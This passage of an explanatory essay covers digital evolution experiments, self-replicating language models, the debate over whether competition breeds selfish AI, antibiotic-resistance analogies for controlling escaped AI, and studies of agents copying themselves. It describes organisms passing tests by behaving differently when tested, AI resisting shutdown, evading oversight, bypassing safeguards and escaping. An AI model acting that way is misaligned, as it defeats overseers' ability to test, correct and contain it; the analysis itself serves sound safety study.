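Ofria then made the test inputs as random as the normal ones. This helped, but organisms evolved that performed the rewarded calculations only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster than its competitors afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the normal environment and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

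Developers test AI models before release, and people worry that a model could behave well in the tests and badly afterwards. Ofria's organisms did this without intending to deceive or knowing what a test was. It required only a test that removed some variants, a detectable difference between the test and normal conditions, and enough heritable variation for selection to favor organisms that responded to that difference.

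A developer who keeps only the models that pass a safety test is selecting in a similar way, but from far fewer candidates. Training also adjusts a single model a huge number of times, and it might find such a difference too. But that would be a different mechanism, and Avida is not evidence of how often it happens. The practical lesson carries over more easily. Ofria fixed the problem by measuring what the organisms did in normal conditions, after two versions of a separate test had failed.

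### Replicators from random text

Tierra and Avida start with a replicator that a person wrote. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tried starting without one. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random characters. Only 10 of the 256 possible characters were instructions, which could move along the string, change a character or copy one elsewhere.

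In each round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one long program and then separated the halves. A program could therefore rewrite both itself and its partner. Nothing rewarded copying, but in 40% of the runs a replicator took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The team examined one replicator that copied itself backwards into its partner, which worked because the replicator's code read the same in both directions.

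Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 rounds, so few of these replicators could have been present from the start. Takeovers were about as common when the team switched off random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

A follow-up from the same Google team undermines that conclusion. The first study's method could detect a replicator only once it had filled much of the soup. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that runs a single program beside random text several times and checks whether copies appear. On average, they tested 5 million programs from the soup before finding the first replicator. Finding one took 29 million completely random strings, but only 450,000 when half the characters were instructions. Interaction between programs was therefore no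 better than well-chosen random text at producing a first replicator, though replicators still needed interaction to spread.

Replicators did not arise in every language. SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction but can express any computation, produced none after billions of runs in the soup. Replicators that the team wrote by hand often took over, so SUBLEQ does allow self-replication, unlike the simulated world of Cotler and colleagues. The team suspects that such replicators are too long to arise by chance, since the shortest had 60 characters, or 25 in a modified version of the language.

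A self-replicator can arise without a designer. This is only weak evidence that one will appear on the internet, because ordinary operating systems stop programs from overwriting each other. An AI model's weights file is billions of characters long, so these results give no reason to expect a model to arise this way. If AI systems become self-replicators, it will be because people built them with the necessary abilities.

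### How many copying errors a replicator can survive

A replicator needs some copying errors to evolve, but too many will destroy it. Lehman and colleagues credit the chemist Manfred Eigen with identifying the limit, known as the error threshold.

Suppose that a genome has L sites and that each copy gets any given site wrong with probability u. If the errors are independent, the share of copies with no errors is

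(1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

Now suppose that the fittest type makes W copies in the time that each of its mutants makes one. Only W × e^(−uL) of its copies are exact. If this number is below 1, the mutants multiply faster than the exact copies do, and the fittest type dwindles away despite being the fittest. It persists only if

W > e^(uL)

With 10,000 sites and an error rate of 0.0001, uL is 1. About 37% of copies are exact, and the fittest type needs an advantage of more than 2.7. At the same error rate, a longer genome soon becomes impossible to maintain:

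| Sites (L) | Average errors per copy (uL) | Exact copies | Advantage needed (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 14% | 7.4 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 |

The formula treats all mutants as equally unfit and assumes none mutate back. Many real mutations have no effect on fitness, so L should count only the sites that affect it. But the general point holds, and microbes with longer genomes do have lower error rates per site.

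Selection usually favours fewer copying errors, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. In one experiment, researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, expecting this to help them adapt. The organisms evolved a mutation rate of zero, which helped them in the short run but left them unable to improve later. Living things can't reach zero, because no cell copies its genes perfectly.

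An AI model with billions of weights would be far beyond the threshold at the error rate in the table, but a computer can check a copied file against the original and copy it again if they differ. This makes the error rate effectively zero, so copying produces almost no variation for selection to act on. The commenter who told CGP Grey that computers copy too accurately for much evolution was right about files. New variants must come from another source, usually people who train or modify models.

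### Language models that train their own offspring

A language model could also reproduce in less exact ways. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, compares five:

| How the model reproduces | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its weights file | The weights, exactly | None | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Writes a program that trains the offspring | The text of the program | Errors in writing the text | Evolves, in very small models |
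| Copies its weights with random changes | The weights | The random changes | Dies out, stops mutating or stalls |
| Teaches the offspring | The text, and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing the text | Copies the text well and the knowledge poorly |
| Copies its weights, then trains the copy on an inherited collection of text | The weights and the collection | Changes to the collection | Untested |

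Other researchers had already shown that AI agents can copy their own weights files. Most of Hintze's experiments concern the second way, which works as follows:

1. A controlling program, which Hintze calls the box, prompts a model with the words "Let there be life!" The model responds by writing out a text, its genome.
2. The box runs the genome as a program, and this produces a second program for training a model.
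3. The second program builds a new model and trains it to write out the same genome in response to the same prompt.
4. The box prompts the new model, and the cycle starts again.

As in von Neumann's scheme, the genome is both a set of instructions and something to copy. A language model chooses each character partly at random, so it sometimes writes the wrong one, and these errors are the mutations. The box cuts the programs off from the internet and from each other's files, which also prevents an offspring from simply copying its parent's weights.

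The first genome was 1,791 characters long and trained a model with about 1.2 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Hintze had an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, write the genome and run the experiments, and he checked the work.

He followed one lineage for three generations and had each model write 20 offspring genomes, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. By the formula above, this is an error rate of roughly one character in 5,400. The other 17 genomes all failed, because nearly any change to a computer program breaks it. In one, the filename for saving the new model changed from "offspring.model" to "ox.tering.model", so the box could not find the model.

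To see whether offspring could inherit a mutation, Hintze added about 1,000 characters of comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and the program still worked. All 20 of that program's offspring had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

### What selection did to them

Hintze then built a deliberately bad copier, with settings that mutations could alter without breaking the program. It could have 24 offspring, but only one or two were likely to be exact copies. He put 100 of these models in a population and gave each the same amount of computation to spend on its own training and its offspring. The population almost collapsed, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of the next three generations. But after 16 generations, the share of exact copies had risen from 5.5% to 92% because two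 mutations had spread through the whole population.

An earlier version of the experiment selected parents only by how little compute they used to replicate and didn't check whether their offspring worked. A mutant that hardly trained its model at all used very little compute, so it supplied 99 of the 100 parents of the next generation. None of their offspring could reproduce, and the population died out.

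Hintze also followed single lineages for longer, using a program that picked the best child at each step. One lineage cut the computation needed for each copy more than 20,000-fold. In the process it lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to earlier pieces, because reciting one fixed text doesn't require it. As in Tierra, selection for efficient copying removed parts that weren't necessary for copying.

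Another lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its success. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions.

A third had to evolve a controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. It played perfectly after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics chip. Its genome varied the controller much more than the rest of the text, so the lineage could try new strategies without losing its ability to copy itself. The language model did not speed this up, since an ordinary program that mutated the controller directly did about as well.

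Hintze also asked other AI models to write a working genome from scratch. Each had up to five attempts and was told what had gone wrong after each failure. Of nine flagship models, five succeeded: GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Laguna S 2.1. Grok 4.7 and Nemotron 3 Ultra failed, and one model was unavailable. The provider's content filter blocked the request to the ninth, Claude Opus 5.5, although it had written Hintze's own genomes as a coding assistant. Two smaller models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, also succeeded. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran on his own computers did.

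### Weights as the genome

Training a new model for every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze tried letting offspring inherit the weights directly. The parent wrote a program that copied its weights, changed a few at random and saved the result. The program also contained a controller for the block-catching game, and parents whose controllers played better had more offspring.

He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor handled 50% of the blocks correctly, and by the end the average had risen to only 57 to 60%. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, because mutations damaged the copying program faster than selection could remove them.

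That rate is close to the worked example above. The ancestor had 10,761 weights, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, so only about 34% of children would have been exact copies. Many changes to a weight do no harm, so these populations were further from the threshold than if every change were harmful. But a version that never mutated would still have had a large advantage.

Such versions evolved in 12 of the populations at the highest rate, where the models came to write two extra characters that turned the mutating instruction into a comment. From then on they copied their weights exactly and stopped evolving. Hintze tried to prevent this in 80 more populations by not letting exact copies reproduce, and all 80 died out.

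He doubts that a lineage of models could evolve by copying its own weights in this way. His results support that doubt for random changes spread across all the weights, but they are less informative about targeted changes, which worked well in the block-catching lineage.

### The cost of teaching a child

The models in these experiments stored almost nothing except their own genomes. A useful language model stores far more information than it could write out in one text, so its offspring would have to learn from it in some other way. Hintze tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest real language models, which has 0.6 billion weights. It was too small to write a genome, so he first trained it to recite one.

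The genome had the parent generate text, then trained a new model from random weights to match the parent's predictions on that text. With 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), this took about two days and $100 to $200 on a rented H200 chip, or three days on a consumer graphics card.

The child learned the genome well, writing a usable version 13 times out of 16, but it learned much less of everything else. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with the parent's 79, and on standard tests it kept only about a third of the parent's lead over random guessing. Hintze also let one child's genome train a grandchild, using just 100 million tokens, and the grandchild could not write a usable genome.

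More training would produce better copies, though it is unclear how much better. Hintze estimates that training 100 children on 10 billion tokens each would take one consumer graphics card about four and a half years. That would produce only one generation of Qwen3-0.6B, and the smallest model to write a genome was 45 times as large.

These costs will fall as chips and training methods improve, and a large company could already afford such an experiment. But an AI system trying to replicate would have little reason to spend days making bad copies of itself when it could copy a file in minutes.

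### Whether such models sustain themselves

Hintze asked whether language models can be alive under a common definition of life, a "self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". He drops the word "chemical" and argues that his small models meet the rest of the definition. An obvious objection is that the models don't sustain themselves, since the box runs their programs, trains their offspring and prompts them to reproduce.

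He replies that no organism is self-sustaining in such a strict sense. Viruses need a cell's machinery, and humans need a mate and nutrients that their bodies cannot make. This seems a fair answer about the definition, but it helps less with the question of whether an AI system could get out of control, because Hintze can end his experiment by switching off the box. A replicator outside a laboratory would need surroundings that its opponents could not switch off so easily.

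Hintze is most concerned about very small models. He thinks somebody could cheaply breed one to exploit a security weakness, the way he bred one to catch blocks. He advises anyone doing similar work to use a sandbox like his. He thinks large models are unlikely to evolve this way for now.

His paper closes by asking any AI model that reads it not to make itself evolve. One of his reasons is that whatever selection doesn't preserve drifts away, so after enough generations the descendants would no longer resemble the original. A planner that copied itself to pursue its own aims might well agree, since it would want the copies to share those aims. The safest way to ensure that is to copy the file exactly, in which case every copy of a misaligned system would have the same aims.

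## Domestic animals and drug-resistant bacteria: whether AI is bred or evolves in the wild

Hintze set the rules for which of his language models had offspring. In Tierra, nobody chose which programs reproduced, and those that copied themselves fastest filled the memory. AI companies also build on some models and drop others. Since 2023, a small group of philosophers, biologists and computer scientists has argued about what kind of evolution this is. Some compare AI systems to domestic animals, which people breed for the traits they want. Others worry that AI will come to resemble drug-resistant bacteria, which have evolved to survive our attempts to kill them.

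### Why competition might favour selfish AI

The argument began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armies subjects AI systems to natural selection, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concluded that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, whatever their makers intended.

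By "selfish" he means only that a system behaves in ways that spread its own kind, often at the expense of others. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because a lioness without cubs is more ready to mate. A gene that made a lion kind to all cubs would soon disappear. By this definition, an AI system can be selfish without wanting anything, just as a lion can be selfish without thinking about his genes.

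Hendrycks checks AI against Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary because their users want different things. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and data, even when they train a model from scratch. Some systems spread more than others because good products sell and rivals imitate them. His example is web browsers. Microsoft stopped people from removing Internet Explorer and required it for some websites, but Chrome still displaced it, and Microsoft's current browser uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

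He then asks which traits would help an AI system to spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also profit from breaking the law when it won't be detected. Or suppose one system is easy to switch off, while a firm relies on another so much in its daily work that switching it off would be disruptive. The second system is more likely to still be in use next year. Nobody in these examples sets out to build a dangerous system, and a careful developer can't prevent the outcome alone, because less careful developers will outcompete it.

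Hendrycks also thinks that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. Twenty years later, AlphaZero taught itself to play better than Deep Blue, and nobody could inspect its reasons in the same way. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned. People do understand the newer systems less well. This mostly makes selfishness harder to spot if it appears, and doesn't mean that the systems are selfish.

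The gap in the argument lies between saying that selection is happening and saying that it favours selfishness. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population, and the formula makes the gap easy to see. If new systems resemble their predecessors closely enough, it reduces to

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / W

Here z measures some trait, w is the number of successors a system has, and W is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if systems with more of the trait have more successors, and negative if they have fewer.

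Suppose that half of all AI systems resist being switched off (z = 1) and half do not (z = 0). If each resister has three successors and each of the others has one, then the mean number of successors, W, is 2, the covariance between z and the number of successors is 0.5, and the resisters' share rises by 25 percentage points, to 75%. If customers dislike resisters and the numbers of successors are reversed, the resisters' share falls to 25%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they don't determine the direction of selection.

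The broad definition of selfishness hides some of this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop AIs that are more intelligent but harder to understand. Such an AI might just be doing what its customers asked. That could turn out badly, but it is very different from fighting its customers for control.

### Darwinian spaces and domestication

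Boudry wrote the main philosophical reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, with Simon Friederich, a philosopher at the University of Groningen. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they use Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces to argue that it is not a typical case of natural selection.

Evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several ways, which can be pictured as the axes of a space. One axis is how accurately parents pass on their traits. Another is whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success or large, erratic ones. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck. Populations that score high on the relevant axes are paradigm cases, and Darwin's theory explains them well. Others are marginal. Empires, for example, grow and shrink, but it is hard to say when one has reproduced. Most computer viruses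 are also marginal, because they copy themselves without varying.

Boudry and Friederich add that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more an intelligent agent directs it. Applied to three cases, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| | Bacteria facing a drug | Pedigree dogs | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where variation comes from | Copying errors and borrowed genes | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly developers' changes to design and training |
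| Size of a typical change | Small | Small | Often large |
| Sources of inherited traits | One parent, plus some neighbours | Two parents | Many earlier models, including competitors' |
| What decides which ones reproduce | The drug and other bacteria | The breeder | Developers, customers and regulators |

The last row matters most for their argument. Biologists usually call an animal domestic if people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. Dog breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or refused to breed from them, and this strong selection made many breeds meek. In terms of the Price equation, aggression covaried negatively with the number of puppies.

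Boudry and Friederich think AI is in the same position. Developers decide which systems to build and release, and they try to weed out deceitful or power-hungry ones. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it makes little difference to the theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold. But Hendrycks's evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from lions, cuckoos and parasites, which nobody bred, so he can't use it to predict what breeders will produce.

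They don't claim that domestic means safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. In these cases the danger comes from what the breeder wants.

Competition can still produce results that nobody wants. Boudry and Friederich respond to this worry by pointing to air travel, which became much safer while airlines competed fiercely. Passengers care about safety, and regulators enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that helped to bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses than aircraft do, and that engineers understand it less well.

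Airlines may be an unusually favourable case, because crashes are widely reported and people know which airline to blame, whereas buyers of AI often can't see what has gone wrong. Hendrycks warned in 2023 that rewarding models for human approval would encourage them to tell people what they want to hear, and Boudry himself describes today's systems as sycophantic. Breeders have produced a trait that many of them dislike, because approval was easier to select for than good advice. Sycophancy is very different from seeking power, but it shows that breeders can control reproduction and still get traits they don't want.

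A clever system might also learn what its breeders are looking for and fake it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since Ofria's digital organisms passed his test without having any intentions to hide. Something similar could happen in AI if release tests screened out a trait that the market rewarded. Boudry and Friederich would ask for evidence that the trait had built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, which seems reasonable.

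### Why intelligence may be a dangerous trait to breed for

In April 2026, the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry published a new warning, *Evolvable AI*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper discusses AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment, as it did among the parasites of Tierra.

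They think that AI research is moving towards the second kind. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that evolves programs for writing code. It picks a program from its archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. The programs can also become better at improving themselves. This is still breeding by the paper's own definition, because, as Boudry points out, people chose the tests (fixing software bugs and solving coding problems), and the tests largely determine which programs have offspring.

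Müller and colleagues have a better argument against the comparison with farm animals. In the passages Boudry quotes, they say that farmers select for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't make an animal harder to control. AI developers select for intelligence, and people control animals largely because people are more intelligent. A sheep bred for problem-solving might get past a fence that holds a sheep bred for better wool.

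Boudry replies that for decades people have selected chess programs for playing strength, and that the programs are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. His paper with Friederich explains that this is a poor test because even the strongest chess program has no representation of what it is, how people trained it or how they can switch it off. Developers have strong incentives to build AI systems that do represent what they are and how people trained them.

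Sheepdogs may be a better example for Boudry's side, since breeders have successfully selected them for both intelligence and obedience. But sheepdogs are much less clever than their owners, and more capable AI would not be. Greater intelligence would not necessarily make an AI want to escape, but it would make any such wish harder to detect and contain.

### Why incomplete control breeds resistance

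Müller and colleagues also argue that if self-copying AI systems escaped and people tried to delete them, any control less than "100% efficient" would favour the systems best at evading it, just as widespread use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria.

The arithmetic for bacteria is simple. Suppose that a treatment kills a share k of the ordinary bacteria and a share j of the resistant ones. Then

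odds after = odds before × (1 − j) / (1 − k)

where the odds are the number of resistant bacteria for every ordinary one. If the drug kills 99.9% of ordinary bacteria and no resistant ones, each treatment multiplies the odds by 1,000. Suppose one bacterium in a million is resistant at the start, and the two kinds grow back at the same rate between treatments:

| Treatments so far | Resistant share |
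|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

A drug that killed 90% of susceptible bacteria would multiply the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria by 10 with each treatment. So a more effective drug selects more strongly for resistance, unless it kills all the bacteria.

Bacteria evolve resistance quickly. Baker says in *Battling Evolution to Fight Antibiotic Resistance* that resistant bacteria typically appear within four years of a new antibiotic. Doctors reported resistance to penicillin even before its large-scale use began in 1942, so some bacteria were resistant after very little exposure to the drug, or perhaps none.

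According to Undark's *AI Alone Won't Solve the Problem of Antibiotic Resistance* (2023), a New York laboratory found in 1949 that low doses of antibiotics helped animals gain more weight from their feed, and farmers began giving such doses for long periods. Low doses leave many bacteria alive, and new mutants keep arising among the survivors. Doctors have found more resistant bacteria in people where farm animals have received more of these drugs.

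But control can succeed without being perfect. In the example above, a population of a billion bacteria contains about a thousand resistant ones, whereas a population of a thousand has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing any. Early treatment can therefore kill an infection before a resistant mutant arises. The smallpox campaign pushed the reproduction number below 1, so it succeeded without vaccinating everyone.

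For AI, much depends on where the variants come from. Selection cannot act on exact copies of a weights file, so the antibiotic argument applies only if someone or something modifies them. People could do this, and so could the systems themselves. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares self-modification to bacteria taking resistance genes from unrelated species. A language model might work out which ability it needs to survive, then find the code for it and add it.

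A system that did this would plan its changes rather than wait for a chance mutation. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, also stresses that AI could pass on improvements it had acquired or designed. Bacteria may therefore evolve too slowly to be a good model for what a capable AI system could do, and people could not rely on stopping the population before a resistant variant arose.

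AI is not certain to escape human control. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, AI will evolve past human controls, as bacteria evolved past antibiotics. Müller and colleagues say only that evolvable AI "may soon emerge".

### Boudry's objections and the authors' answer

Boudry responded in a letter to the journal and in a longer essay, which Quillette also published as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He agrees that AI evolving freely in the wild would be dangerous, but thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close we are to it.

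Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about models whose weights anyone can download. Müller and colleagues say that when thousands of people copy and modify such models, the result looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. A company might select for docility, then a social media platform might select for attracting attention and a criminal for breaking into computers. Boudry answers that selection by many different people is still breeding. Medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and dog owners have bred dogs for so many different traits that no single type took over. If criminals breed harmful AI, their intentions explain the harm, much as the pursuit of profit explains addictive cigarettes.

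Many breeders prevent convergence only if they want different things. Dog owners disagreed about size and shape, but most wanted a dog that didn't bite them, and most dogs don't bite their owners. Nearly everyone who uses an AI agent will want one that finishes its task despite obstacles. If some users fail to distinguish safeguards from ordinary obstacles, thousands of independent choices could favor agents that bypass safeguards, even if Boudry could still call the process breeding.

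Boudry also compares escaped AI to computer viruses. Attackers and defenders have competed for decades, and no virus has infected every computer, although some change their own code. He expects something similar from feral AI. He thinks the escaped systems could win permanently only if one of them improved itself faster than anyone could respond.

Yet most computer viruses change because human programmers write new versions, not because they evolve by themselves, as he and Friederich point out in their own paper. The record is therefore evidence of how well defenders have coped with human attackers, and much weaker evidence of how they would cope with attackers that reproduce, vary and plan.

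His other example of an arms race, antibiotics, is less reassuring than he suggests. Policy@Manchester (2025) reports that regulators had not approved a new class of antibiotics for over 30 years. Bacteria haven't defeated medicine, but defenders can do badly in an arms race that is still going on. Defenders do have the advantage of foresight. Sanford Burnham Prebys' *Evolving antibiotic resistance under pressure* (2025) describes research on the mutations that help a common hospital bacterium survive drugs. This research might let doctors tailor treatment to the patient.

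Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that even breeding can go wrong, because testers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Similarly, potato breeders could not read a plant's genes, and some of their new varieties turned out to be poisonous.

Even a long run of tests without a failure can't rule out a low failure rate. If a system fails with probability p each time, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. So 10,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system used ten million times a day under the same conditions would fail about 3,000 times a day. The real rate could be zero, but the tests can't establish that. If the system behaved differently when tested, its failure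 rate in use could be even higher.

Müller and colleagues also point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, without explicit instructions in one study and by breaking into other machines in another. This copying didn't result from evolution, as they acknowledge, but it weakens one of the barriers between AI being bred and AI evolving in the wild.

The disagreement over the phrase "Wuhan moment" was partly a misunderstanding. Boudry objected that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in bats and other animals for a very long time, whereas AI has only ever been under human control. Müller and colleagues say the comparison was about ignoring a known danger and did not imply that AI has a similar evolutionary history. In their account, scientists knew all the plausible routes by which a new animal disease could reach people before the pandemic,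 and stricter rules could have made those routes safer.

Finally, they appeal to precaution. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration's principle that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They then say that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst that experts think possible. This goes further than the declaration, which still requires measures to be cost-effective.

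The difference matters less for measures that both sides support. Boudry thinks that self-replicating AI agents should probably be illegal. But according to the research centre's summary, Müller and colleagues want centralised human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Under such a rule, companies probably could not keep publishing weights for anyone to copy. People who value open models would want a better estimate of the risk before giving them up.

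### What an escaped animal keeps

If an AI system escaped, it would start out with the traits its developers had bred into it. A reader of Boudry's essay makes this point with dogs. Wolves are wild, but feral dogs descend from animals that people bred. They may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. By the same reasoning, any AI that escaped would be feral rather than wild.

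This observation comes from a comment, not a study, but the dingo fits it fairly well. Dingoes descend from dogs that people brought to Australia more than 3,000 years ago. They hunt for themselves and are much less attached to people than pet dogs are, but they rarely attack anyone. Escaped dogs can be friendly towards people and still do other kinds of harm, since they kill sheep and can carry rabies.

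An escaped AI system that made exact copies of itself might keep its original character even more faithfully than a dog does. It could also lose that character much faster. A dog's temperament depends on many genes, and undoing centuries of breeding takes many generations. But people who download an AI model can often remove much of its safety training with a little further training, and a system able to modify itself might do the same to itself.

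Boudry and Friederich think advanced AI systems would probably plan their own evolution rather than undergo blind selection. If so, the values they had when they escaped would matter a great deal, because they would use those values to decide what to change. But even if each system planned its own changes, selection would still act among them. If some systems chose to stay few and harmless while others chose to spread, those that spread would soon outnumber the rest. To prevent this, the systems would have to agree on limits and enforce them.

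### Whether AI has anything to protect

Francis Heylighen, a complex systems researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, offers a deeper reason to think that AI bred for usefulness is safe. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces values to the fact that living things must keep rebuilding themselves or die. Natural selection has given them internal substitutes for death, such as bitter tastes, that steer them away from danger before it kills them. An animal spits out a bitter berry without first finding out whether it is poisonous.

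Language models have no such history. A model doesn't maintain its own electricity supply, and it stops if the power fails. Because people select models for usefulness, Heylighen expects the models to be submissive. He worries more about chatbots that encourage users' delusions than about ones that want to rule. He concludes that current models have no drive to survive or dominate.

This is a good argument against assuming that anything intelligent must want power as humans do. It is weaker against instrumental convergence, which requires only a goal and the ability to plan. Heylighen replies that an AI system could never list every possible obstacle to its goal, let alone work out how to remove them all. But a planner can act on one obstacle without listing the rest, and a scheduled shutdown would be easy to notice.

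Boudry also says that models absorb human values from the text they learn from. Those values include fear of death and love of power as well as kindness, since evolved creatures wrote the text. He thinks models sometimes produce deceptive or threatening answers because they draw on this text to continue the kind of story the prompt has started. If he is right, the answers are poor evidence of an evolved drive, but they could still do harm if the model is connected to software that carries out its decisions.

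Heylighen's reassurance does not extend to AI agents that reproduce independently. If agents had to obtain electricity to make more copies of themselves, and the copies varied, selection could give them values that conflict with ours. They might compete with people for power supplies, or become something like a computer virus that can think. He therefore advises against giving AI agents the ability to replicate, and cites Müller and colleagues in support.

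### How to tell breeding from an ecosystem

Boudry, Heylighen, and Müller and colleagues agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced and evolved outside human control, and that they do not normally do so yet. Regulators who want to prevent this need to know when a system is getting close to doing it.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

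| Property | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | The system can start new copies or instances by itself |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next |
| Variation | The system can rewrite, retrain or merge its parts |
| Selection | Rewards, sales, user engagement or evasion decide which versions last |
| Access | The system can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or similar resources |

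They mention an agent that improves its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. Such an agent can change even if its weights stay fixed, so an assessor who looked only at the weights would miss some of what its successors could inherit.

Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, including its prompts, memories and added components. They would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision. They call these rules thresholds, although most are simple prohibitions rather than limits on how much of a property a system may have. Still, an inspector could check whether the rules are followed, which isn't possible with a general warning about evolution.

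A single escape would not settle the argument about ecosystems. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an essay by a biologist, says that computers could evolve to succeed humans only if they replicated without human help and kept getting better at it. Stronger evidence would be a population of AI agents that obtained its own computing power, persisted through many rounds of copying, and contained more and more variants able to survive attempts at removal. Investigators would also have to check whether people were making the improvements. If they were, the population would be unusually persistent criminal software, which Boudry already expects.

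Hendrycks's original claim needs a different test, because he thinks selection can favour selfishness while companies are still in charge. If he is right, each generation of commercial AI systems should be more inclined to resist shutdown or evade oversight than the last, even though developers try to breed those traits out. If Boudry and Friederich are right, the traits should become rarer. Boudry cites a commentator who says newer models score better on alignment tests, which fits his view. But behaviour in ordinary use is better evidence than a test result, as Ofria found.

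## Computer worms and AI agents that copy themselves

In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. It contained no instructions to damage anything. To avoid slowing a machine down with duplicates, it checked whether another copy was already running there. Morris worried that administrators would fake a running copy to keep the program out, so he had it ignore the result one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until the machines could do little besides run them. By a rough estimate, 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet, became almost unusable.

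The Morris worm caused harm only by copying itself faster than its author intended. Many later worms also carried code meant to do damage. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). NotPetya caused over $10 billion of damage later that year.

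These worms could use only the attacks their programmers had built in, so patching a few known flaws was enough to stop them. An AI agent could instead look for a new way into each machine. Researchers have begun to measure how well agents can break into machines and install copies of themselves, so this part of the debate no longer has to rely on analogy.

### Copying to a machine that is already open

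*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test in which researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked AI agents to create a separate running copy of themselves on a device they could already access. To count as a success, the copy had to start up, respond to requests and keep working if the original stopped.

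The team built 32 agents, each from a different language model, and gave each one ten attempts to copy itself, with no instructions on how to do so. Eleven were able to copy themselves. A model with 14 billion weights, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded in 10% of attempts, and one with 123 billion succeeded in 70%.

The team mostly chose models whose weights anyone can download. An agent that runs on a closed model, such as OpenAI's o1, can copy only the software around the model, because the weights stay on the company's servers. If OpenAI shut those servers down, the original and the copy would both stop.

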